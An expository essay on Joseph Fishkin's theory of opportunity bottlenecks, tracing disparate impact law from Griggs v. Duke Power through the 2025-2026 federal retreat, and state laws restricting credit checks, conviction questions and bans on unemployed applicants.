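| **Mild** | A licensing exam for children's anaesthetists. Leave it alone. | One employer's dislike of red hair. The law can usually ignore it, unless it adds to a larger bottleneck. |

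Opponents of credit checks in hiring place them in the top right quarter. Areheart and Stein use the example of the anaesthetists, whose work requires rare skills and whose mistakes could kill a child. Areheart and Stein therefore see good reason to keep a single narrow route into the job, especially as alternative routes would be costly to design. Fishkin uses prejudice against red-haired people to explain why American law forbids some kinds of irrational discrimination and ignores others. He accepts that such prejudice may exist somewhere, but it is too rare to limit anyone's life much.

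Albertsen found the top left quarter puzzling because he could not easily see what Fishkin gained by calling a bottleneck legitimate if it might still be a problem. Part of the answer is that legitimacy concerns each employer's reasons, while severity depends on what all the employers do together. If 90 of the 100 employers had good reasons to require English, each of them would be acting reasonably, but Marta could apply for only ten jobs. It would make sense to pay for her English lessons, but not to blame the employers or force them to hire her.

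Fishkin says that whether to pass a law depends not only on a bottleneck's place on the chart but also on how well the law would work and what drawbacks it would have. He addresses the principle to any institution that shapes opportunities, including a firm that can simply drop a requirement from its job advertisements.

### How a minor rule adds to a major bottleneck

The last step is to ask how a requirement affects other bottlenecks. Fishkin imagines an economy in which women have trouble finding most kinds of work. Some employers prefer men, others have rules that happen to exclude more women than men, and a few of these latter employers set a minimum height.

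Suppose women face some such obstacle at 70 of the 100 jobs in a town, and employers add a height rule to four of the other 30. A short man who could apply for all 100 jobs can still apply for 96. A short woman goes from 30 jobs without an obstacle to 26, a loss of more than an eighth. The rule is mild when judged by height alone, but it makes a severe gender bottleneck worse. This is why Fishkin supports disparate impact law, which lets women challenge such a rule unless the employer can show that the job requires it.

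Fishkin also gives the real example of Ozark Air Lines, an American carrier whose minimum height for pilots excluded 93 per cent of women and about 26 per cent of men. In *Boyd v. Ozark Air Lines*, the airline showed that its cockpits made some minimum necessary, but the court found the rule much stricter than safety required and ordered the airline to lower it by several inches. The new rule was milder and more legitimate, and it let in some short men as well as many women.

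A small bottleneck can also loosen a larger one. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, once sued a small Korean-owned cleaning company in Chicago that recruited only by word of mouth. Nearly all its workers were Korean immigrants, who made up 3 per cent of the relevant labour market. In 1993 Judge Richard Posner ruled for the company. He held that it used word of mouth because this was cheap, and added that immigrants are often victims of discrimination themselves and that businesses like this one are "the first rung on the ladder of American success". Fishkin thinks these added remarks make good sense as a point about bottlenecks, though they had nothing to do with efficiency. If most other employers were reluctant to hire Korean immigrants, a firm that mostly hired them would have made opportunities in Chicago more plural. He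 suggests something similar about Newark's rule that its civilian employees must live in the city, since the rule reserves some jobs for people who have fewer chances elsewhere.

These arguments depend on facts about the whole labour market, which a lawsuit against one employer seldom produces. Fishkin calls Posner's claims about immigrants plausible but debatable, and notes that they were outside the evidence in the case. He concludes that legislatures and agencies, which can investigate more widely, should take the lead in deciding which bottlenecks matter. Otherwise any employer that hires from a favoured group could claim to be correcting for discrimination by others.

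### Helping people through and around

Marta could be helped through the bottleneck with English lessons, or around it with more jobs that don't require English. Fishkin thinks the best balance between the two depends on what is feasible and what else a society values. In his second post for Brookings, he explains that the remedies are partly meant to change incentives, so that families needn't spend everything they have on getting themselves or their children through.

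In his first post for Brookings, William Galston pointed out that tens of millions of immigrants had entered the United States since the mid-1960s, and that many had settled in communities whose workplaces don't require English. He called this "opportunity pluralism" that had come about without government policy. Governments can also protect paths around an English requirement. The EEOC, for example, has regulated employers' English-only rules out of concern that they could shut out many workers.

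Sometimes only one remedy is acceptable. Fishkin argues that helping people pass as members of another race would be the wrong response to race discrimination even if it were easy, because racial identity matters too much to people for anyone to ask them to give it up for a job. The only acceptable remedy is to reduce the discrimination. In other cases, the requirement should stay. An ambulance service shouldn't hire a dispatcher who can't understand the callers, so an applicant who doesn't speak English needs lessons.

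The two remedies can also work against each other. Fishkin's example is discrimination against people considered unattractive. A government could pay for everyone to have straight teeth, or even noses of a fashionable shape, but this might narrow the standard of beauty and lead to harsher treatment of those who still fell short. If the government paid for nothing, crooked teeth would become a mark of poverty, and appearance would add to the bottleneck of class. Fishkin admits that he has no perfect solution, but he favours pressure against appearance discrimination, together with public help for at least some disfiguring conditions.

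Something similar could happen with English. If free lessons worked for nearly everyone, employers would have little reason to keep jobs open to people without English, and an elderly refugee who never managed to learn it would be worse off than before. This is a reason to create paths around the bottleneck as well as offering lessons.

Another response is to give money to people who cannot get through the bottleneck. Fishkin agrees that this helps, but he thinks they also have good reason to want something worthwhile to do. He cites Rawls's view that developing one's abilities and using them in skilled work for others is one of the main human goods.

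### Disability

Wheelchair access shows why Fishkin separates severity from the number of people affected. He imagines a world in which people in wheelchairs cannot enter most buildings. This bottleneck is strict because people can't work or testify in a building they can't enter, and pervasive because so many important buildings are inaccessible. He thinks it would justify a strong response even if few people used wheelchairs, and that the law is well placed to provide one.

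Disability also complicates legitimacy. A candidate might do a job very well with an assistive device that the employer doesn't provide. Rejecting her seems legitimate if the employer judges how she would perform without the device, but his reason disappears if he judges how she would perform with it. Fishkin acknowledges in a footnote that his scale allows either answer. Choosing between them means deciding who should fairly pay for the device, which predictions of her performance can't settle.

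Areheart and Stein thought the book had left disability largely unexplored, and they applied the method to American benefits. They argue that the system treats being disabled and being able to work as opposites, an idea they trace to the Elizabethan Poor Laws. To claim Social Security Disability Insurance, a federal benefit for disabled people who have worked long enough to qualify, a person must first leave her job. She then receives nothing for at least five months, and a successful application often takes several years. Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled people in need, shrinks by about 50 cents for almost every dollar the recipient earns.

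These rules allow people to work, but make them choose between a job and a secure income, and make it hard to change course later. Areheart and Stein compare this with Fishkin's account of workplaces that force people, especially women, to choose between a demanding career and a large part in raising their families. In both cases each path may be open, but hardly any path leads to both of the things most people want. Looking for these forced choices is a useful addition to the method, because a simple count of open jobs wouldn't show them.

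Areheart and Stein have weaker evidence that the benefit system itself keeps people out of work. They cite a 2008 article by Howard Bose on people off work because of a work-related injury or illness. After six months away, they have a 50 per cent chance of returning, after a year 25 per cent, and after two years only 2 per cent. Areheart and Stein conclude that benefits in effect prevent people from returning to work. But the people with the worst injuries stay away longest, so the chances would fall over time under any system.

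They judge the bottleneck severe but find its legitimacy harder to assess, since some disabled people cannot work whatever help they receive. They add that disabled people who do find work usually end up in jobs with low pay and status, and that state training programmes tend to keep them there because they mostly teach low-level skills. Such programmes help people through the bottleneck in one sense, but only to a few of the opportunities on the other side.

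### Which purposes and which paths count

Fishkin's method requires judgments about which goals are legitimate. He defines a bottleneck as legitimate to the extent that it serves "goals that we deem to be legitimate", and Albertsen doubts that such a broad definition is useful. Dascălu explains that Fishkin wants to look at each institution's mission, so a requirement may be legitimate in one setting and arbitrary in another. For example, an English test makes sense for an airport's air traffic controllers but not for its gardeners.

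But the mission itself may be bad. A provincial government might require all its clerks to speak the majority's language because it wants to keep a minority out of public office, and the rule would serve that purpose well. Fishkin can reply that a clerk's job is to serve the public, and that the rule should stand only if it helps clerks do that. This is a good answer, but a requirement can predict performance and still be illegitimate. If a shop's customers dislike foreign accents, an applicant's accent may well predict her sales. Fishkin discusses a similar case, in which customers prefer not to buy from minority sales clerks. American law forbids the shop to turn those clerks away, even if sales suffer, because society has decided on independent grounds that race is not part of merit. He admits that deciding which reasons are unfair depends on "public policy judgments", and his method doesn't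 determine what those judgments should be.

In some cases, a bottleneck's low severity limits the damage. In his book, Fishkin is untroubled by Christian colleges with arbitrary admission rules, because no occupation depends on attending one. Outsiders needn't agree on whether an institution's mission is good if it controls few opportunities, but they do need to agree on the provincial government's mission because it controls a great many.

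Measuring how pervasive a bottleneck is requires judging which paths are worth having. Fishkin says in a footnote that a full analysis would include family and community roles, some of which may matter more than jobs, and that some jobs are so awful that they "count for little". Suppose 20 of the 40 jobs open to Marta are dangerous and badly paid. If they don't count, the English requirement applies to 60 of 80 worthwhile jobs, or 75 per cent rather than 60. A requirement at five jobs would still apply to only about 6 per cent. People with very different ideas of a good job could therefore agree that a requirement at sixty jobs is severe and one at five is mild.

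They would find it harder to agree about Galston's immigrant communities. A job in a restaurant kitchen where nobody speaks English may be the start of a career, or the worker may never manage to leave it. Galston's point is strong if most of these jobs lead to careers, but he doesn't say what they pay or what they lead to. In his reply for Brookings, Fishkin discussed class and the cost of college but didn't address the point about English.

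The argument that entry standards encourage effort could apply to English too, since newcomers may learn it precisely because they can find so little work without it. Fishkin answers that people already have strong incentives to get through a severe bottleneck, and he distrusts paternalistic arguments for limiting opportunity. His answer seems right for English. If the 25 employers of cleaners and packers dropped the requirement, Marta would still gain access to 35 more jobs by learning the language, and someone with two jobs and no free evenings could apply for the other 25 immediately. The answer would be less convincing for a school subject that hardly anyone would study if colleges didn't require it. Fishkin gives no evidence about how much less effort people would make in such a case.

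Dropping a requirement can also allow favouritism. If the warehouse stops using an English test, its manager may fill the vacancies by asking his staff to recommend their relatives. American law generally allows this, as Fishkin notes, because it gives workers no general right to selection on merit.

On The Inequality Podcast, Fishkin suggested that gatekeepers should find out which of their criteria most favour the children of highly educated people. They could then rely more on their other criteria and still select on merit. The warehouse, for example, might ask each applicant to pack boxes for an hour. This would be fairer to Marta than either the English test or the cousins, but the method doesn't ensure that the manager will do it. The chart shows where the existing requirement falls, but not where its replacement would, so the case for dropping the test is incomplete until someone works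 out how the warehouse will choose instead.

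## Griggs v. Duke Power and the spread of general ability tests

Long before Fishkin wrote about bottlenecks, American judges were asking whether hiring tests suited the job. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Fishkin believes the lawyers and judges behind it were acting on something like the anti-bottleneck principle, though they had no name for it.

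### A diploma and two short tests

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Until the day the law took effect, Duke Power kept black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina out of the better "inside" jobs. On that day the company introduced two short written tests, the Wonderlic Personnel Test and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, with a pass mark near the national median for high school graduates. It had also required a high school diploma since 1955, but many white workers without diplomas already held inside jobs and kept those jobs. Fishkin notes some evidence that the company offered the tests to existing staff as an alternative to the diploma because the diploma rule was also blocking white workers from promotion.

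A group of black employees sued. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that good intentions do not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds". He explained that black people had long gone to inferior, segregated schools, so they were less likely to have a diploma or pass a written test. Duke Power had assumed that its requirements would improve its workforce, but had not shown that either had much to do with job performance. The Court held that any test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

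The ruling created disparate impact law, under which a neutral rule can be illegal because it falls harder on one group and the employer cannot justify it. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. In 1978 four federal agencies issued joint guidelines that told employers to validate any test with a disparate impact, which means producing evidence that it fits the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three steps that a case now follows:

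1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

### Why it mattered that other employers used the same tests

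Many companies adopted ability tests after 1964. Lawyers at the EEOC soon noticed, and in 1966 the agency issued its first guidelines, which told employers to choose tests by "specific job-related criteria". The plaintiffs in Griggs cited a series of earlier testing disputes, several of which involved the same two tests. They warned that if Duke Power won, any employer in the country would be "absolutely free" to do the same. When Congress extended Title VII to government employees in 1972, a House report similarly objected to the civil service's use of general ability tests that had no direct connection to specific jobs.

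In Fishkin's reading, requiring ability tests to fit the job moves them both down and to the left on his chart of severity and legitimacy. Employers have to give up tests they cannot justify, so the remaining ones are more legitimate. A test designed for one kind of work suits only some jobs, so no single test controls entry to most of them.

Suppose 60 of the 100 vacancies in a town use the same general test, and the half of applicants who fail it are shut out of all 60. Now suppose the employers switch to six job-specific tests, each covering ten vacancies and each with the same failure rate. The average applicant is still shut out of 30 vacancies, but if results on the six tests are unrelated, only one applicant in 64 is shut out of all 60, because the rejections are spread across more people.

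In practice, people's results on tests for different jobs would be related, because a quick reader with a good memory has an advantage on most written tests. Fishkin allows for this when he warns against any "cluster of closely correlated tests". But a judge who asks whether a test suits an electrician's job will not learn how closely its results match those of the test for clerks. Requiring tests to fit the job therefore does more to make each test legitimate than to make the tests differ from one another.

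*EEOC v. Consolidated Service Systems*, the case of the Korean-owned cleaning company that recruited by word of mouth, shows why it matters how many employers recruit the same way. Fishkin imagines an ethnically divided society in which most employers recruit by word of mouth, shutting everyone outside the dominant group out of most jobs. The Chicago company was one small firm, and its narrow recruiting may even have widened the city's opportunities. The plaintiffs in *Griggs* told the Court what other employers were doing, but Judge Posner had no such evidence about Chicago. Because of an earlier ruling by the same court, the EEOC did not argue disparate impact in its appeal and claimed instead that the company had intended the imbalance.

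### The white beneficiaries

Fishkin argues that most of the people who gained from Griggs were probably white. The Court cited census figures showing that 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of black men. That gap made the diploma rule a case of disparate impact, but the rule also excluded about two thirds of white men.

The table applies these percentages to an invented group of 1,000 men, three quarters of them white.

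| | White men | Black men | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 750 | 250 | 25% |
| With a diploma | 255 | 30 | 11% |
| Without a diploma | 495 | 220 | 31% |

White men make up more than two thirds of those without diplomas, and they would be a majority of that group wherever they were more than about 57 per cent of the population. Black men still gain more in proportion to their numbers when the company drops the diploma rule, because their share of the men it would consider rises from 11 to 25 per cent.

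These figures cover people who could now be considered, not people hired. Fishkin says only that a white majority among the beneficiaries is "quite likely", since that depends on who applied to Duke Power afterwards. He adds that among staff already at the plant, the rules hit black workers much harder, partly because so many white workers had already been promoted.

The ruling also created no new jobs, so each person hired without a diploma took a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with one. Fishkin argues that this did more than transfer jobs from one group to another. If a manager who could no longer consider diplomas preferred a candidate without one, that candidate must have been better by the company's remaining criteria. The argument holds if diplomas did not help predict performance, as the Court in effect found. If they helped even a little, the manager was choosing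 with less information, and some of the new hires may have been worse. Fishkin concedes that Duke Power's requirements may have raised the overall quality of its workforce, but he argues that the company had to find a way of doing so that did not create such a severe bottleneck.

Burger seems to have had more than race in mind. In a passage that doesn't mention race, he wrote that history is full of people who did excellent work without the usual certificates, and that diplomas and tests should not become "masters of reality". Fishkin suspects the passage was personal, because Burger had worked for an insurance company by day while studying law at night at a school without much prestige. Fishkin takes "masters of reality" to describe how a credential requirement can be self-fulfilling, since someone rejected for lacking a diploma never gets the job in which she could have shown, and further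 developed, her ability.

The same pattern appears in *Boyd v. Ozark Air Lines*, the case about pilots' height. Short men could not have brought the case, because Title VII does not protect people from height discrimination. They still benefited because the court changed the rule for everyone.

Courts nearly always lift an unlawful job requirement for everyone. Fishkin discusses a rare possible exception, in which a Domino's Pizza restaurant refused to employ men with beards. About half of black men and 3 per cent of white men have a skin condition that can make shaving cause infections. The court told the restaurant to exempt black men with severe cases, though its wording was inconsistent and it may not have known that white men can have the condition. An exemption for black men alone does little to loosen a bottleneck. Fishkin also doubts that it would be lawful, since a white man with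 the same condition could complain of disparate treatment.

### If general tests really do predict best

Amy Wax, a law professor, argued in a 2011 article that the preference for job-specific tests rests on a "fallacy". She wrote that measures of general cognitive ability are "generally the best predictors of work performance for all types of positions", which would mean that Griggs steers employers towards tests that predict performance less well.

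Fishkin doesn't dispute the claim, but argues that it would not settle the matter. No test is perfect, and employers can choose among many measures that differ in cost and accuracy. Some are good at finding the few outstanding candidates, and others at screening out the weakest. Fishkin thinks people overlook that measures also differ in how much they reinforce existing bottlenecks. He would accept some loss of accuracy to avoid a society in which everyone's prospects depend on one test.

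How much loss is acceptable depends on numbers that Fishkin doesn't give. Suppose a general test would fill 80 of a town's 100 vacancies with people who do the job well, and a variety of specific tests would fill 77. Three more vacancies would be filled badly, but people who do badly on the general test would gain a real chance at many jobs. Most people would probably think this worthwhile. If the specific tests filled only 60 vacancies well, few people would think so, particularly if the badly filled jobs included nursing and operating cranes.

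Wax's claim also raises a problem that Fishkin's reply doesn't address. Fishkin says that a test with a strong enough justification survives any disparate impact challenge. If a general test predicts performance well in every job, each employer can prove this for its own jobs and win in court. The third step would not help the plaintiffs, because no alternative would be equally effective. Every employer in town could then lawfully use the same test, which would restore the bottleneck that worried the EEOC in 1966. Disparate impact law can loosen a bottleneck made of bad tests, but it gives plaintiffs no way to challenge a good test because too many employers use it.

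The cost of proof deters employers too. VerBruggen (2025), in *Fight Bias and Legalize Meritocracy*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, complains that judging a test has become a courtroom "battle of the experts" over which skills it measures and where the pass mark should be. He writes that employers win most of the suits they defend, but that the expense and bad publicity give them a reason to choose the method with the smallest disparities, even if it works less well. He accepts that Griggs concerned a company with a history of segregation and tests of no obvious relevance, but he objects to applying the same doctrine to employers who have chosen their tests with care.

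This deterrent discourages good tests as well as bad ones, though a pluralist might welcome it for keeping any one test from spreading. An employer that stops testing may instead rely on unstructured interviews or hire its employees' relatives. VerBruggen has a point when he says that objective, transparent procedures help prevent discrimination.

### Justice Scalia's thumb on the scales

In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters sued for disparate treatment, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor. The majority held that the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact suit.

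Justice Antonin Scalia agreed, and warned that the Court would sooner or later have to decide whether the disparate impact provisions were compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. He wrote that the provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales", because they often require employers to look at the racial results of their policies and make decisions based on those results.

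Fishkin replies that race matters only in deciding which rules a court will examine. The remedy is the same for everybody, and Duke Power did not have to favour any black applicant. He also points out that the metaphor assumes the scales were accurate. Michael Briscoe, a black firefighter, later brought the suit that New Haven had feared. People had complained that some of the examination's questions did not apply to the city, and that candidates with relatives in the fire service had the study materials before others could get them. White candidates without such relatives were at the same disadvantage. On this view, a better examination would have measured candidates more accurately. Briscoe lost because he could not show statistically that the city's weighting of the examination's parts had a disparate impact on black candidates.

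*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) gives Fishkin stronger support. Connecticut chose supervisors using a written test that had a disparate impact on black candidates, then compensated by promoting enough black employees to bring the overall numbers roughly into line. The plaintiffs were black women who had worked as temporary supervisors for two years before failing the test. The Supreme Court ruled for them and held that promoting other black people could not cure an unjustified test, whereas Connecticut should have won if the law existed to move jobs from one race to another.

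Teal and Griggs answer the charge that courts hand out jobs by race, but Scalia was also concerned with what employers do to stay out of court. New Haven discarded an examination after seeing the race of the people who had passed, though no judge had ordered it to. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the pressure to avoid lawsuits is widespread, because almost every qualification or hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group. Fishkin decides against extending the law to social class for a similar reason: almost every employment practice affects classes differently, so employers would have to justify nearly everything they do. He needs to explain why race and sex are different. The best available answer is that courts can require proof of a substantial disparity, which would reduce the pressure on employers without removing it.

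### Groups and individuals

Other critics think Fishkin makes too little of race. In *Bottlenecks and Antidiscrimination Theory* (2014), a review essay on his book, the law professor Samuel Bagenstos describes two rival accounts of why discrimination is wrong. According to the "anticlassification" account, it judges individuals by an irrelevant trait and so denies them opportunities for which they are qualified. According to the "antisubordination" account, it helps maintain a social system in which certain groups are always at a disadvantage. Both accounts can explain why the Supreme Court struck down segregated schools and bans on interracial marriage, but their supporters disagree about disparate impact and affirmative action.

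Fishkin's account fits neither description. He cares about individuals, like the supporters of anticlassification, but the harm he describes can occur without anyone classifying them. He shares the other side's interest in social structure, but his theory applies even if the people stuck at a bottleneck don't form a group or know about one another.

One objection is that this misses the point of civil rights law, which Congress passed because of what the country had done to black people. Primus (2003), in *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact*, had already defended this historical view. He described laws against disparate impact as a race-conscious way of reallocating opportunities between racial groups, but argued that they were constitutional. He recognized that they would be easier to defend as a way of detecting hidden prejudice, but objected that this would treat racial inequality as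 the work of prejudiced people today and hide how much of it the country had inherited.

Fishkin answers that the subordination of a group matters because it limits the lives of the individuals in it. He adds that history belongs in the analysis wherever its effects persist, and that looking at individuals spares courts from deciding who really belongs to a group. The law already protects someone whom an employer mistakes for a member of a racial minority.

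In Griggs, Fishkin's approach and the group-based one lead to the same result. Someone who cares about groups would welcome the rise in the black share of eligible men from 11 to 25 per cent. Fishkin would welcome that too, along with the 495 white men whom the company would now consider for inside jobs. The two would disagree about a reform that helped many poor white applicants but left the racial gap as wide as before. Fishkin would count it as a success, though an incomplete one while race remained a severe bottleneck. A defender of the group-based view could call it a failure of civil rights law, whatever else it achieved. Fishkin accepts that discrimination law serves several principles, so he needs to prove only that the law serves others besides this critic's, not that the critic is wrong.

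### White plaintiffs

Fishkin admits that his principle cannot explain why white people may bring disparate impact claims, because he sees no larger bottleneck in American life that holds white people back. In *Meditz v. City of Newark* (2011), a white man challenged Newark's rule that its civilian employees must live in the city, because the rule excluded more white applicants than others. A lower court ruled for the city, but an appeals court revived his case.

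Fishkin explains the claim by a separate principle of evenhandedness, which lets white people make any claim under Title VII that black people can. Congress does not always follow this principle. The federal age discrimination law, for example, protects older workers but not younger ones. For race, Fishkin suggests that the Constitution may require equal protection of white people, and that evenhandedness may help the public accept the law while changing little in practice, since white people seldom need its protection.

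The Supreme Court has since strengthened the principle, holding in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that courts cannot require more of plaintiffs from majority groups. Ames concerned disparate treatment, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that its reasoning also covers disparate impact. If white plaintiffs used disparate impact law more often against rules like Newark's, the harm could be greater than Fishkin expected, because courts would be striking down rules that, on his account, make opportunities more plural.

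### The federal retreat since April 2025

In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and other federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281; JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

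On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and told the EEOC that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions based on race. It took up Scalia's suggestion that disparate impact might survive as "an evidentiary tool" for exposing intentional discrimination, and it relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Primus had warned against this reading in 2003.

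The opinion would change the second step most. An employer would only have to show that a practice was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that ordinary requirements were job-related. The opinion's examples include aptitude tests and high school graduation, the kinds of requirement that the Supreme Court struck down in Griggs. The Office of Legal Counsel reconciles its opinion with Griggs by stressing Duke Power's segregated jobs and the date it introduced its tests, which suggest that the company may have intended to discriminate after all.

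If courts agreed, little would remain of the effect Fishkin admires. Any employer could defend a general test as a sensible way to find capable people, without showing that it suited a particular job. But Congress put the words "for the position in question" into the statute, and a court would have to explain how a general presumption satisfies them.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and does not end private claims or claims under state law. The EEOC has nevertheless begun to withdraw its guidance. On 30 June it withdrew two documents nearly forty years old, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports, and in late October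 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Fishkin wanted agencies to lead in deciding which bottlenecks matter, but for now that work falls to state governments and to private plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley, who sued over Workday's hiring software. A rejected applicant rarely knows how other people scored, let alone how many other employers use the same test. A company that brought back the Wonderlic test today would face little risk from the EEOC, but it could still lose a lawsuit brought by an applicant who obtained that information.

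## Credit checks, criminal records and refusals to hire the unemployed

States and cities were loosening hiring bottlenecks long before the federal retreat. From the mid-2000s they passed laws to help job applicants who had poor credit, had criminal convictions or were out of work. Fishkin begins his law article with these laws because he thinks the legislators were applying something very like the anti-bottleneck principle. Economists have since measured what the credit and conviction laws did, and some of their results are awkward for supporters of that principle.

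### Laws that protect no recognised group

In 2007 Washington became the first state to stop most employers from using credit reports to choose staff, and nine other states had passed similar laws by the end of 2013. Oregon, New Jersey and a few cities acted against job advertisements that told unemployed people not to apply. "Ban the box" laws remove the box that applicants with a criminal conviction must tick on application forms. These laws began to spread after San Francisco and Boston adopted them in 2005.

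Lawyers usually argue for a new kind of protection by comparing the people it would cover with racial minorities. They ask whether these people share a trait they can't change, lack political power, and have suffered discrimination in the past. People with poor credit fit this pattern badly, because they may not know their credit is poor and it may be good again in a few years. People with convictions fit it even worse, since a court has found each of them responsible for a crime and, on some theories of equal opportunity, they had a fair chance and wasted it.

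Racial disparate impact partly explains these laws. Black and Hispanic Americans have lower credit scores on average than white Americans, and are more likely to be unemployed or imprisoned. But Fishkin read the records of the state debates and found that race was seldom the main argument and that in some debates nobody mentioned it. He accepts that some supporters may have avoided the subject for tactical reasons.

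Most of the laws on convictions and unemployment still let employers reject people on these grounds at the end of the hiring process. This makes little sense if discrimination is wrong because it demeans people. It would be like banning advertisements for male applicants while letting employers hire only men.

In Fishkin's account, legislators were worried about how common these practices had become, how many people they affected, and how they added to the difficulties of poor people and racial minorities. These concerns don't depend on a history of mistreatment. If credit checks were new and most employers had just adopted them, he would still see enough reason to act at once.

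### One employer's credit check and everybody's

In 2010 Jacqueline Berrien, then chair of the EEOC, said that the share of employers using credit checks had risen from 35 to 60 per cent in a decade. Her figures came from surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, an association of personnel managers, and legislators in several states cited the same surveys. Vermont's legislature started its comparison in 1996, when fewer than one employer in five used the checks.

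Suppose a town has 100 similar employers, and a woman has fallen behind on her medical bills. If only one employer would reject her over her credit, she can apply to the other 99 and is barely affected. If 35 would, she has 65 left, and if 60 would, she has 40. Each of these employers treats her the same way, however many others check credit. The survey figures may overstate her difficulty, though, because they count employers that run checks, not jobs that require good credit. An employer that checks only its accountants counts as much as one that checks everybody.

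The internet had made credit reports quicker and cheaper to get, and the credit bureaus had begun to sell versions designed for employers. The recession then damaged many people's credit, and the share with scores below 600 rose from about 15 per cent to about 25 per cent in 2011. In the Illinois senate, Dan Harmon argued that "you don't need good credit to drive a forklift", but that people do need a job to restore their credit. His opponent Matt Murphy replied that legislators should trust employers to decide. Harmon answered that so many employers checked credit that people in debt could not escape it.

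Employers have no obvious reason to pay for these checks. Fishkin found no credible evidence for the credit industry's main argument for them, that credit history predicts misconduct at work. The evidence on job performance was mixed. One research team found no link between credit records and performance appraisals or dismissals, while another found a link between credit scores and supervisors' ratings.

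Fishkin argues that a poor screening method can still be profitable if it is cheap. An employer with 200 applications for one job, 50 of them from people who would do it well, can discard 80 for bad credit, save many hours of reading, and still have plenty of good candidates. The same reasoning can lead an employer to exclude everyone who is out of work, because a few of them lost their last job through incompetence and finding out which ones takes time. The United States had about 1.5 applicants for each opening in 2007 and 6.9 at the peak in 2009. Employers therefore have the most reason to use these rules when more people than usual are in debt or unemployed.

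On this account, the law does not need to stop every credit check. The state laws exempt many jobs that involve handling money or financial information, and some exempt banks altogether. These are a small share of all jobs, so a person with poor credit can still apply for most of the others.

### Delaying the question about convictions

A ban-the-box law lets employers ask about convictions later in hiring, such as at an interview or after choosing finalists. Fishkin thinks the delay matters because employers judge people more crudely early in hiring than at the end. Rejecting everyone with a conviction is a quick way to thin out a pile of applications, but an employer that does this may discard people it would have hired after meeting them.

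A 2005 report that Fishkin cites found that 60 per cent of employers would not, on first consideration, hire someone released from prison. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 employers reject every applicant who ticks the criminal-record box on the application form, but 20 of them would sometimes hire a man with an old conviction if they talked to him first. Banning the box, which Fishkin describes as "more of a nudge than a shove", gives him a real chance with those 20, even though no employer has changed its standards for the final decision. The other 40 will interview him, ask about his record and turn him down, and the time this wastes is the law's main drawback.

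Whether a conviction is a legitimate reason to reject someone is harder to settle than whether poor credit is. Fishkin cites evidence that after enough years without an offence, former offenders are no more likely than other people to be arrested. Researchers disagree about how many years this takes, and an arrest rate is only a rough guide to behaviour at work. Fishkin adds that a legislature may want employers to look past convictions even when they do predict something, because the public is safer when former prisoners have jobs. The share of American adults who had been to prison rose from 1.8 per cent in 1991 to 3.2 per cent in 2007.

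Fishkin also saw a weakness in the policy. Research by the sociologist Devah Pager suggested that talking to an employer in person makes a conviction less damaging, but much more so for white applicants than for black ones.

### How far the laws reach

By 2014, eleven states and more than fifty cities and counties had passed ban-the-box laws. Many covered only public employers or government contractors, but those in Massachusetts, Hawaii, Minnesota and Rhode Island covered private firms too. Congress passed a similar rule for federal agencies and their contractors in 2019. Fishkin also counted fifteen states with other, mostly older laws that, with exceptions, stop some employers from rejecting people because of their convictions.

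The other two kinds of law have spread less. In *No More Credit Score*, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag counted ten states and three municipalities with credit-check laws, and 31 other states that had considered one. New York City passed its law in 2015. Demos, a think tank that campaigns against the checks, called it the strongest in the country because its exemptions were narrower than most. Fishkin lists only two states and four cities with laws about unemployed applicants. Three of the cities (New York, Washington and Madison, Wisconsin) forbid employers to reject people for being unemployed, while the other laws cover only job advertisements.

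Employers still check credit widely. The personnel managers' survey found that 47 per cent of employers did so in 2012, and OnLabor's *Credit Checks in Employment* puts the figure at more than 51 per cent.

### What happened when states restricted credit checks

Ballance and colleagues had no data linking individual workers' credit records to their jobs, so they compared small areas defined by the Census Bureau. They took areas where the average credit score was below 620, the usual threshold for a risky borrower, and measured how residents' employment changed after a state restricted credit checks. They compared this change with the changes in higher-scoring areas of the same state and in low-scoring areas of states without such a law.

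Employment in the low-scoring areas rose by 3.7 to 7.5 per cent relative to the others. Using one of the more cautious estimates, Ballance and colleagues put the gain at about 70 jobs a year in a typical area. They also looked at commuters who could work on either side of a state border. Residents of low-scoring areas became more likely to work in the state with the law, which makes it less likely that the gains came from some other improvement in their neighbourhoods at the same time.

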